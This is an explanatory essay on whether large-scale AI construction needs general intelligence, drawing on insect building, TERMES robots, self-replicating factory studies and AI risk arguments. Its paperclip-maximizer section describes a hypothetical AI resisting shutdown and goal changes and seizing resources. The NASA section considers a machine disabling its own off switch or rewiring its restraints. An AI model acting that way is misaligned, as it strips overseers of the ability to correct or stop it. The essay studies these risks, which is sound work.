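# Does an AI that can build large structures need human-level intelligence?

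## The question and the argument for a narrow builder

Some scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a machine that builds on a vast scale, making factories that copy themselves, structures in orbit, or whole industries that serve one purpose. Would such a builder need a mind as versatile as a person's, or could it consist of a very large number of parts that can each do only one job? Honeybees and beavers are narrow builders. Their hives and dams work well and are large for the animal's size, but neither animal could build what the other builds. People can build both, and much else, without an instinct for any of it.

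The question matters because the usual reasons for fearing a powerful AI concern what it might want. A machine that understands the world broadly and has its own aims might pursue them against its makers' wishes. Rebellion seems unlikely from a machine that knows only how to weld a seam, or even from a million such machines. If machines this narrow could together build cities and orbital stations, people could have the construction without that danger.

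### What the bee can and cannot do

The example of the bee and the beaver comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity. It opens his entry *General intelligence* on the online reference site Arbital. Yudkowsky writes that a human who looks at the two animals "imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure of internal reinforcement". Nothing in human ancestry prepared anyone for that thought. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn an enormous variety of things that chimpanzees do not. Yudkowsky infers that some set of factors, found in human brains but not in chimpanzee brains, adds up to a capacity for learning domains that evolution never built in as instincts. He calls this capacity general intelligence.

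Yudkowsky returns to bees in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. They argue that humans might have turned out like bees, with a separate patch of brain for every task. Nobody could then have built a nuclear reactor before growing a brain area for it. Instead, more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also gave them spears, agriculture, guns and reactors. They conclude that these tasks must share some underlying pattern, which human brains exploit again and again.

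Beehives support the case for a narrow builder. Bees have nothing like human versatility, yet together they build a regular and efficient structure, so building as such does not require general intelligence. However, bees cannot build something different when a hive is the wrong thing to build.

How far this carries over to machines depends on a distinction between design and execution. Design is working out what to build and how; execution is carrying out a plan that already exists. Natural selection settled the general form of the hive over millions of years, and the bee executes it. The example is therefore good evidence about execution and says very little about design. Anyone who wants machines to build something new has to get the design from somewhere, whether from people or from other machines. (Nor are bees creatures of pure instinct. Raihani, in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*,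 discusses a paper in which bumblebees solved a problem they had never met before. One such finding does not make a bee an engineer, but it does mean that the bee in the argument is a little simpler than the bee in the field.)

### Narrow, general and human-level

A narrow system is competent in one bounded domain and cannot learn or act well outside it. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, that Deep Blue could find winning chess moves but could not play checkers, a simpler game, or drive to the store for milk. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including unfamiliar ones.

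Generality comes in degrees. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a variant of its methods broke records at chess and did very well at Atari video games. These methods were more general than Deep Blue's, but neither program's methods could handle a task like fetching milk.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging how general a system is by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They describe two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, then to the grocery store, then to her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, find a way round the rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. A narrow builder would be a large collection of separately memorised skills, like Alice's routes. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges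 that there is no mature formal theory of generality, so people may disagree about whether to call some systems narrow, such as one that designs bridges and can pick up tunnels with some extra training.

Human-level intelligence is a stronger condition than general intelligence, because it must be about as broad and capable as a person's. People tend to conflate the two because humans are the only clear example of either, and Yudkowsky warns against this. Evolution gave humans specialized abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, along with whatever makes them general. A mind without those specialized abilities might be weaker than a human mind overall and still be highly general. A large builder might therefore need to learn unfamiliar domains, but not as well as a person can. The worry about its motives depends more on how broad its understanding is than on whether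 it matches a human, so an argument that a builder would be harmless has to show that it doesn't need general intelligence. Showing that it needs less than human-level intelligence is not enough.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* calls human generality an illusion. It argues that evolution made people specialists in the skills of physical survival, and that their limits show when an educated person tries to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Yudkowsky agrees that people have limits. They cannot match the best chess programs, and a tiny program that stores the answer to one deliberately scrambled puzzle can beat any mind at that puzzle. He claims only that humans learn far more kinds of thing than chimpanzees do. This weaker sense of generality is enough for the question about builders, which depends on whether one system could learn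 metallurgy, then logistics, then how to persuade a planning committee.

### Motives, horizons and paperclips

Having aims is different from having broad understanding. Agency means choosing actions over time because of their expected effects on the world, and like generality it comes in degrees. AlphaGo has some agency inside the game, since it chooses moves that lead towards a winning position. Yudkowsky observes that a tired opponent would also make a win more likely, but AlphaGo could not telephone Lee Sedol in the middle of the night to spoil his sleep, because it has no model of telephones, sleep or people and no way of acquiring one. A general AI with the same task might learn that it had a human opponent, that humans play worse when tired, that they wake up to answer phones, and that some internet services can place calls. Each of these facts belongs to a different domain, and a plan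 that uses them all requires understanding every one, which is why Yudkowsky's fuller account of general intelligence includes planning across domains as well as learning about them.

Systems also differ in horizon, which is how far into the future they take account of the consequences of their choices. AlphaGo's horizon ends with the game. A system that aims to maximise a company's profits over the next century has a much longer horizon, and many more kinds of action could serve its purpose.

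The motivation problem is the danger that a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. Goals can go wrong in many ways, but resistance may seem to need a further explanation, because a machine with a dull goal has no obvious reason to care whether anyone switches it off. The standard explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

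Bostrom also popularized the usual illustration, the paperclip maximizer. This is a very capable general AI whose only final goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible. All five intermediate aims on Bostrom's list would help it. It would protect itself, because it can't make paperclips after someone switches it off. It would keep its goal intact, because it would neglect paperclips if engineers changed its goal to making staples. It would try to become more intelligent and develop better technology, since both raise output. And it would acquire resources without limit, starting with iron and energy, then land, and eventually the matter that people need to live. The harm follows from an open-ended goal and enough competence to pursue it, without any hatred of people.

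In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made much the same point as Bostrom's thesis. Minsky argued that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts this reasoning but stresses that the thesis covers a wide range of goals, not all of them, and that the relevant goals concern the future. For example, a system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring a power station.

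In the usual story, the paperclip maximizer builds factories, then the industries that supply them, and eventually expands into space. A single mind supplies the motive, the designs and the supervision, and the danger comes from combining all three. The argument for a narrow builder is that an AI could build the factories without such a mind.

### The argument in five premises

This argument is a reconstruction from positions that different people have defended. Drexler comes closest to holding all of it.

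1. Size comes from repetition, so the size of a structure does not measure the intelligence of its builder. A wall of a thousand kilometres may take no more ideas than a wall of ten metres, only more bricks and more time. A critic denies that very large structures are small ones many times over, and expects new kinds of problem to appear as the scale grows.

2. Complex engineering divides into subtasks within the reach of narrow systems. One participant in an online discussion, *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, takes this view of fusion power: there are about ten viable reactor designs, and they "just" need thousands of person-years of engineering to settle the details, all of it work that humans could do themselves in short, self-contained pieces. A critic denies that hard projects come apart so cleanly, because the choices within one piece keep changing what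 the other pieces have to do.

3. Dividing the work, joining the results and repairing what fails also needs no general intelligence, or people can do it. The "or" matters a good deal here, since a project that leaves this work to people still relies on general intelligence, though not on a machine's. A critic replies that coordination and repair are exactly where general intelligence earns its keep, and that on a vast project there would be too much of both for people to handle.

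4. Skill at these tasks does not bring general competence with it. Among the positions that people have seriously defended, *General intelligence* lists the view that an AI could at a given moment be a superhumanly good engineer and not very good at modelling human psychology. Critics, Yudkowsky among them, deny that the gap would be wide or would last, because they think difficult engineering draws on much the same mental work as other difficult problems.

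5. Without general competence, a system's motives cannot cause a catastrophe. Even if AlphaGo wanted to win at any price, it would have no idea that telephones exist. A critic denies that disaster requires so much breadth, and suspects that a system with a long horizon and a modest knowledge of the world outside its trade could already do terrible damage.

If all five premises hold, a builder of any size could consist of narrow systems, with people in charge where necessary, and nobody would have reason to fear its motives. However, the premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Those about repetition, subtasks and coordination concern feasibility. If one of them is false, the narrow builder may be unable to complete the orbital station, which would be disappointing but not catastrophic, unless its owners then turned to a more general system to finish the job. It would be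 hardest to notice if the premise that engineering skill stays narrow failed, because the builder might keep working perfectly while its abilities became more general. The last premise concerns only motives. A builder could satisfy it and still do great harm by accident or on the orders of someone who intended it.

Drexler's own position differs from the reconstruction in two ways. First, he proposes a large collection of task-focused AI services in place of one general agent, and he regards the collection itself as a form of general intelligence. On his view, construction on a vast scale may still need general intelligence, but no single agent has to have it. Second, on the fifth premise, he bases the case for safety more on the limits of a system's task in scope and time than on what the system does not know. He argues that the best possible translation program would have to understand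 sport, chemistry and human motives, but would still only turn one string of text into another.

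## Large structures built by simple rules

The first premise says that size comes from repetition, and termites are the best natural evidence for it. An essay on robot swarms published by O'Reilly describes the workers that build a mound as blind and less than a centimetre long. Justin Werfel, a Harvard researcher who studies them, said in a report carried by the radio station KIOS (2014) that the largest mound on record was 42 feet tall, or nearly 13 metres. That is about 1,280 times the length of a worker, if not more. A person building in the same proportion would put up a tower over two kilometres high. (*Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* gives a figure of over 8 metres for the largest mounds, which is still 800 worker-lengths.)

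*Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014), a news release from Harvard's engineering school, describes a termite colony in Namibia that takes a year to build an 8-foot mound. During that time, wind and rain wear the mound down and many of the termites die. The work still goes on, so whatever keeps the work coherent can't depend on any one termite's memory.

### How a half-finished nest guides its builders

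Each insect in a colony seems to work as if it were alone, yet the result looks coordinated. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation in 1959, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. He studied termites rebuilding their nests and concluded that the coordination depends mainly on the nest. A particular arrangement of material prompts a termite to build. Its work changes the arrangement, which prompts the next action, by that termite or another. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek for "sting" and "work". Each worker responds to the structure as it stands, so none of them has to remember what the others did or know what the finished nest looks like.

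The mechanism is easiest to see in a solitary wasp, *Paralastor*, which digs a narrow hole about 8 cm long, lines it with mud and then builds a mud funnel over the entrance. The funnel takes five stages, from a straight stem to the sides of a bell, and each finished stage is the cue for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp finished the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A round hole is the cue for starting a funnel, and the wasp apparently had no rule for patching a hole.

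Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1995), in *Modelling the Collective Building of Complex Architectures in Social Insects*, tested the idea in simulation. Their agents moved at random through a three-dimensional grid and laid bricks in response to the bricks around them. The agents did not communicate and had no plan, but with the right rules they built coherent structures that resembled wasps' nests.

The right rules were hard to find. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, a random search through possible rules produced nothing interesting, so the modellers worked backwards from natural nests. They found that agents build a structured shape only if the cues for different building stages do not overlap. If they overlap, an agent can mistake a late stage for an early one, much as Smith's wasp did. The error then stays in the nest because agents in this model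 cannot remove bricks, according to later slides from Rose-Hulman (2023).

Biologists still disagree about which cues termites use. The traditional account is that workers leave a "cement pheromone" in the soil they deposit, which prompts workers to add more soil there. Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2019), in *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*, point instead to the shape of the surface. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, researchers put termites in artificial arenas with raised features. The termites picked up pellets wherever they happened to be, but dropped them mostly where the surface curved sharply or where one material met another. Water evaporated fastest in these places, so the termites probably sense curvature through evaporation. Green, Bardunias and colleagues (2017), in *Excavation and aggregation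 as organizing factors in de novo construction*, say the building process as a whole is poorly understood. Termites show that small, limited workers can build something very large, but nobody can yet write out their rules and show that they are enough.

### TERMES

With robots, engineers write the rules. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) started from the structure a user wants and derived rules that would produce it. Their system, TERMES, uses small robots that carry foam bricks and climb over what they have already built. Each robot is 17.5 cm long, shorter than the 21.5 cm square bricks it lays.

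The user first specifies which positions in a three-dimensional grid should contain a brick. Before construction starts, a program converts this into a map of the structure as seen from above. Each square on the map shows the final height of its stack of bricks, and an arrow between each pair of neighbouring squares shows which way robots may travel. Because a robot can climb or descend only one brick at a time, every square needs a route in and a route out with steps of at most one brick. A robot also can't force a brick into a gap between two others, so each row has to grow outwards from a single starting point. The program assigns arrows row by row and backs up whenever they form a loop or cut off a square. It either finds a workable map or establishes that none exists for the given starting brick.

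The map works like a set of traffic rules. It doesn't assign bricks to particular robots or set when each brick is laid, and it works for any number of robots. All of them carry the same map and run the same program. A robot collects a brick, follows the edge of the structure to the entry point, climbs on and follows the arrows. Infrared sensors detect the black-and-white markings on the bricks and any dangerous drop, ultrasound detects the structure and other robots nearby, and an accelerometer registers tilt. The robot keeps track of its position by counting squares from the first brick. It has no overhead camera, and its only information about what the other robots have built is what it can detect in the squares next to it.

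A robot carrying a brick uses the map and these local observations to decide whether it may build. Let *h* be the current height of a stack and *H* its final height, and let the robot stand on square 0. It may add a brick there only under these conditions:

- Square 0 is unfinished: *h*₀ < *H*₀.
- Every square *i* with an arrow into square 0 is either higher or finished: *h*ᵢ > *h*₀ or *h*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ.
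- Every square *j* with an arrow out of square 0 is level with it, unless the final step between them will be too high to climb anyway: *h*ⱼ = *h*₀ or |*H*ⱼ − *H*₀| > 1.

If all three hold, the robot moves one square forward and puts the brick down on the square it has just left.

Suppose the target is a row of three stacks with heights of one, two and one, and the first brick is already in place. The first robot to arrive finds the middle and far squares empty, so it lays a brick in the middle. The second robot can't raise the middle stack to two, because that would leave a two-brick drop to the far square, so it moves on and lays a brick there. The third robot finds the middle and far stacks level and adds the top brick to the middle. The robots lay the bricks in the right order, although none of them has a list of that order.

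Werfel and colleagues proved that robots following these rules on a valid map will always complete the target. They had to show that the robots never block their own routes, never make a required brick impossible to attach, and never place conflicting bricks. They also had to rule out deadlock, in which bricks are still missing but the rules allow no robot to add one. In a deadlock, an unfinished neighbour would block each unfinished square, forming a chain of blocked squares. A later square can block an earlier one only when the earlier one is higher, and an earlier square can block a later one only when the two are level, so two neighbours can't block each other. The chain therefore never doubles back, and because the arrows contain no loops, it must end at a square where a robot is allowed to build, which contradicts deadlock.

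The physical system had three robots and 48 bricks. In one filmed run the robots placed nine bricks on a partly finished castle in 23 minutes, and in another they placed 16 on a branching structure in 31 minutes, both without errors. A simulated team of 20 built a larger tower. One physical robot also built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours. A person had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, including once because it had fallen off and once because of dust on a sensor. People corrected smaller errors by hand and replaced each brick the robot took from the supply.

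That amounts to one reset for every five bricks. At the same rate, a wall of a thousand bricks would need two hundred resets. Better hardware would surely improve on this research prototype, but Werfel and colleagues expect misaligned bricks and broken robots in any large enough system, however unlikely each failure is. Robots would need further abilities to deal with them. The critic of the first premise has a point here, because problems that hardly matter on a staircase would be routine on a very large wall. The proof covers whether robots can move and place bricks, but not another problem of scale, which is whether the bottom brick can bear the weight of the stack.

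### Robots without a target

A later experiment left out the target. In *Robotectonics*, Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2026) put small wheeled robots in a 67 by 56 cm arena with 200 plastic cylinders around its edge. A projector drew a fading trail of light behind each robot, imitating the chemical trails that ants leave. The robots steered towards brighter light, picked up cylinders where the light was dim and dropped them where it was bright. Where several robots lingered, the light grew brighter and attracted more robots, and a pile formed. The robots gathered the cylinders into one large round pile when they followed the light closely, but left them scattered when they followed it weakly.

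Changing the sign of one setting made the same robots dig through a bank of cylinders instead of building piles. Harvard SEAS's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants* suggests that such swarms might eventually build in hazardous environments or help to explore planets. The robots still relied on a webcam to track them and a central computer to calculate the light trails they used to communicate, but the computer did not give them a plan.

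The robots produced only piles and tunnels, which are far simpler than a castle. Giardina and colleagues did not try to distinguish useful shapes from useless ones, and they suggest adding a way to select between outcomes next. *No Plan, No Problem* (Scheffler, 2025) reports more regular results from the University of Pennsylvania, where robots built honeycomb-like structures without a plan, though only in simulation and with rules that people had devised.

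### Where the intelligence went

The computer scientist Alona Fyshe warns against assuming that the builder of a complex structure is intelligent in *What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026), an article for the Canadian AI institute Amii. She observes that no single wasp intends to build the whole nest. Her warning applies to the builders, not to the source of the design. Evolution was that source for termites, wasps and bees. For TERMES, people chose the castle, invented the building rules, proved that the rules work, and gave the bricks magnets and notches that help a clumsy robot align them. *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) similarly observes that in systems like TERMES, the agents coordinate locally but someone else has specified the final shape.

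The program that draws the map is a narrow system. It searches through arrangements of arrows and uses no information about what the structure is for. This helps the argument for a narrow builder, since it means that narrow software can also help turn a design into instructions. A robot's decision about one brick is as simple on a large structure as on a small one, but the program must first find a valid map of the whole structure. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of squares, although Werfel and colleagues expect typical structures to take much less.

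Compiling a plan in this way moves intelligence from execution to design. The builders can need very little, but they can make only what the design and their rules allow. TERMES robots are much more versatile than bees, because they build something else when given a new map. Werfel and colleagues also wrote rules that let robots choose at random between a small fort, a small tower and a pair of staircases, but the user provides the options. The robots can cope if someone adds or removes bricks while they work, as long as the change is consistent with the building rules. However, they can't invent a new kind of brick or recognise that a structure is in the wrong place.

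Insects are probably more flexible than this comparison suggests. Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz attribute a colony's flexibility partly to individuals changing their behavior when something disturbs them or their surroundings. For example, mound-building termites make bricks from moist soil, and the larger and smaller worker castes make bricks of different sizes. When researchers varied the material in an experiment in *Building mud castles*, the termites changed how they made the bricks and how fast they moved them. A TERMES robot can't adjust this way because its gripper fits one handle on one type of brick.

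"Instinct" is therefore misleading if it suggests that insects repeat the same movements whatever happens. A machine that could adjust its technique in a similar way could handle more variation in its materials without understanding anything outside construction. But the researchers changed the termites' building materials, not what they had to build, so the experiment is evidence that termites can adapt how they build and leaves open whether they could design anything new.

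## Self-replicating factories and the intelligence their planners assumed

People provided both the TERMES robots and their bricks. An AI that built whole industries would have to make its own robots, and the machines that make them, from raw materials in the ground. Engineers have been planning such factories for more than forty years. Their plans are a good test of the first premise, because a factory that copies itself grows by repetition.

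### Von Neumann's constructor

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Many people thought it obviously couldn't. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists their objections. One is that no number of cars can make the assembly line that built them. Another is that a machine that copies itself from a description seems to need a description that contains a description of itself, which contains another, and so on for ever.

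Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description in two ways. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. A controller runs the other two, and a stored description covers all three. The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate in the new machine and switches that machine on. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it symbol by symbol without interpreting it.

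The constructor has to respond to the content of the description, but this takes very little understanding. In von Neumann's informal version, the machine moves around in a large supply of spare parts. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the kind specified on its tape, and throws it back if not. When it finds the right part, it joins it to the last one and moves on to the next instruction. Von Neumann later proved that the logic works for an imaginary machine in a grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states.

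Living cells reproduce in much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and separately copies the DNA for its offspring. It follows instructions blindly, so when a virus inserts its own, the cell carries them out until it fills with virus particles and bursts.

A replicator supplied with spare parts needs fewer instructions because much of the building has already been done. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. At the other extreme, a machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed elements would need instructions for every step from the atoms up. The amount of instruction a replicator needs therefore depends on how ordered its surroundings are, and lunar soil has very little order.

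### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team in a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara worked out how a self-replicating factory might operate on the Moon. In one of the team's two designs, a 100-tonne "seed" lands and unpacks into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up the surrounding soil, a chemical plant extracts the useful elements, and other machines cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

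The team estimated that the seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, enough for a complete copy. Both numbers are rough. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much, and its estimates for the separate subsystems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. Its growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, although the surrounding text just says "years". *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a 2012 study that reduced the seed to 7.7 tonnes.

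Whether the factory can copy itself depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and information that it can supply. Closure is hard to reach because each new machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has *P* parts, and making each one requires an average of *r* parts that the factory doesn't yet have. Those parts require more parts in turn, so the full list is *P*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). The list grows without limit if *r* is one or more. Otherwise it comes to *P*/(1 − *r*), so an *r* of 0.5 doubles the list and an *r* of 0.9 makes it ten times as long.

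The team argued that closure must be possible because the machines in the world's economy already make all the machines in it. That is a fair argument about parts, but people run that economy, so it doesn't show that the machines could operate without people. The team also acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

A factory has to process far more soil to achieve the last few per cent of closure. On the team's figures, it could supply over 90% of its own materials by processing between 2 and 14 kg of lunar soil for every kilogram of factory. To reach 100%, the team's design, which uses 18 chemical elements, would have to process 45 kg. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg, or almost 300,000 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the remaining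 5–10% as what it called "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Later designers have tried to avoid the problem by keeping the factory simple. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, warns that the parts list grows exponentially with the number of unique parts and concludes that standard parts are essential. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also favours common minerals and simple machines, but with nuclear fission for power. The NASA team had rejected a nuclear plant for one of its designs as too heavy and too hard to copy. Even choosing the simplest factory seems to take some engineering judgment.

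### Who was supposed to do the thinking

The NASA team's basic design is fully autonomous because the team wanted to know whether the factory could run without people. A central computer would schedule production, order inspections and repairs, and respond to emergencies. The team estimated that the whole program for replication would take up at most about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory card today. It compared this with 10¹⁰ bits for the human genome and 10¹⁴ for the human brain. Program size is a poor measure of intelligence, since a long list of fixed instructions can take up more memory than a clever program. But the team clearly expected the factory to run on a large, detailed program rather than an AI that could do an engineer's job.

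The NASA team also considered three ways of using people. Workers on Earth could control the machines directly or supervise an on-site computer that handled the routine work, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares remote control with the "broadcast architecture" for very small machines, which receive much of their information from outside. The NASA team conceded that a lunar factory might be uneconomical without a few people on site to handle unforeseen problems, which it was much less sure how to automate than the expected work.

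*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory operated by astronauts, or by people on Earth if it is on the Moon. Earth supplies its most complicated machinery. This is the version of the third premise in which people provide the general intelligence. However, the team of astronauts has to grow along with the factory. If the team grew in proportion, a crew of ten would become more than ten million people after the factory doubled 20 times.

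The NASA team also asked how little intelligence a machine would need to find and disable its own off switch, a separate danger from uncontrolled copying. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought that such a machine would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding or rewiring itself. A paving robot needs none of these, but a factory that does its own repairs already needs to inspect and rebuild itself. The team warned that a machine able to analyse its components for maintenance might also be able to rewire the parts meant to restrain it. If such a factory is safe, it is because it can't form new concepts or write its own programs.

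### From 100 tonnes to the mass of Mercury

If every factory copies itself once per cycle, a 100-tonne seed becomes 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes of factory after *n* doublings. The last column below uses the NASA team's pace of one doubling every two calendar years, after two years to set up the seed.

| Doublings | Factories | Total mass | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 tonnes | 22 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million tonnes | 42 |
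| 32 | 4.3 billion | 430 billion tonnes | 66 |
| 62 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ tonnes | 126 |

Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes, so the factories would outweigh it during the 62nd doubling. Growth could be faster if all the factories worked together on each new copy. The first copy would take one working year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on. The time to build *N* factories is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is close to ln *N* + 0.58, so the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of doubling. This is how the team got its figure for annual output of a million tonnes after ten working years. Ordinary doubling gives about 51,000 tonnes.

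The stored design doesn't have to grow, because the last factory can carry the same 10¹² bits as the first. This is the best case for the premise that size comes from repetition, since mass can increase by a factor of more than a billion billion without any new ideas, provided that the same factory keeps working.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed dismantling Mercury to support the launch of self-replicating probes. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) how they combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart. They worked through the physics and concluded that humanity could be ready within decades to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Epoch AI calls this kind of work exploratory engineering and would like to see more of it with explicit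 assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Calculations of mass and energy can show that the project is physically possible, but they can't show that a fixed set of instructions would be enough to complete it.

### What changes as the factories multiply

A design has closure only for a particular raw material, and the NASA team designed its factory for soil from the lunar plains. About three billion factories would cover the whole Moon. They would reach that number before the 32nd doubling, only about halfway through the doublings needed to match Mercury's mass. After that, the factories would have to dig deeper or go elsewhere. On Mercury they would dig through a rocky crust and mantle into a large iron core, where a plant that extracts metals from loose soil would be little use. Someone would have to design equipment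 for each layer in advance, or the builder would have to design it along the way.

At the NASA team's nominal 1.7 megawatts per factory, enough factories to match Mercury's mass would use about 5.6 × 10²⁴ watts. That is roughly 1.5% of the Sun's total output, and more than 30 million times the sunlight that falls on Mercury. Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, so the factories couldn't stay packed together on the planet. They would have to spread out in space, with a different layout and a different way of moving materials. Crowding would slow growth much earlier. On a flat surface, factories surrounded by others have no room to build copies, so only those at the edge can multiply, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. The NASA team hoped to delay this by running transport channels through the interior.

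Suppose a fault affects one factory in a million each year. It would probably never appear among the first thousand factories, but after 40 doublings it would appear about a million times a year. The critic of the first premise is right that growth brings new problems. Many of them wouldn't need a clever repairer, though, because a replicating system can abandon broken factories and keep growing. If one factory in ten failed for good in every cycle, the number of working factories would still multiply by 1.8 each time, and doubling would take only about 18% longer. A flaw in the shared design is much more serious. If a seal fails after thirty years, it fails in every factory of that age, and new copies will have the same seal.

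The parts that are hardest to make, called vitamin parts, have to be imported, and imports must double whenever the factories do. If vitamin parts make up 4–10% of the mass, 20 doublings would require between 4 and 10 million tonnes of them, much of it chips and precision equipment. It is reassuring that people who control that supply can stop the growth. But a factory that depends on these imports can't approach the mass of Mercury unless the industry that makes its chips grows too.

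These problems limit the first premise but don't refute it. A factory can expand a great deal by repeating the same design while its surroundings stay much the same, but it needs a new design when they change.

### The industrial explosion

The most recent of the three plans is set on Earth and starts from existing industry. *The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages through which robots might come to build more and better robots.

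In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch them work and give each of them detailed advice. Forethought thinks physical output might rise about tenfold as ordinary workers and firms catch up with the best, and as people whose office jobs have disappeared move into manual work. AI does the planning and people carry out the plans, which is the reverse of what the argument for a narrow builder assumes.

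In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A large array of different machines would probably make parts for one another and replicate as a group, rather than each robot copying itself, so each machine could have quite narrow abilities. Forethought estimates that the number of robots might at first double about once a year, although its appendix gives "a few years" in one place. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

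One of its calculations compares what American factories produce in a year, $2.6 trillion, with the value of their equipment, $5.4 trillion (Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip). At that rate, the equipment could reproduce its own value in about two years. Forethought suggests that control by very capable AI might make this two to four times faster. Another calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought lowers it to about a year by assuming that AI also replaces the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

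The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and their number might double in days or weeks. Forethought bases this estimate on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It suggests that tiny replicators might have something like instincts for when to stop copying themselves and start building more complicated machines, or they could wait for instructions from an AI. Such a replicator might be no more intelligent than a termite, though someone would still have to invent it.

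Forethought expects this growth to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Its doubling times are therefore based on plentiful general intelligence and aren't evidence that narrow systems would do as well. Removing the bonus for superhuman management doesn't solve this, because the two-year figure comes from factories where people do everything the machines can't.

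### Hands, repairs and new machines

Drexler thinks pictures of humanoid robots building humanoid robots misrepresent how manufacturing works. In *Toward deep automation*, he imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. Each device is about as specialized as a machine can be, and much of mass production already works this way.

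Human-like dexterity still matters for jobs such as assembling a unique machine. Drexler calls automating these jobs "among the most challenging and least important aspects of automation". The jobs are hard to automate because they vary so much. He considers automating them unimportant because they come up rarely and aren't part of the continuous flow of production, so people can keep doing them while the cost of everything else falls.

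An obvious objection is that a rare job can still stop a factory. If each of the 1,000 devices in Drexler's chain works 99.9% of the time, failures are independent, and every device must be running, the chain runs only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Storing half-finished parts between the devices would help a good deal, and so would more reliable devices. But somebody still has to find, reach and repair each broken device, often in a way that nobody planned. The NASA team seems to have expected this work to be demanding, since it gave the mobile assembly and repair robots 40 times as much memory as the mining robots and at least 400 times as much as the paving robots.

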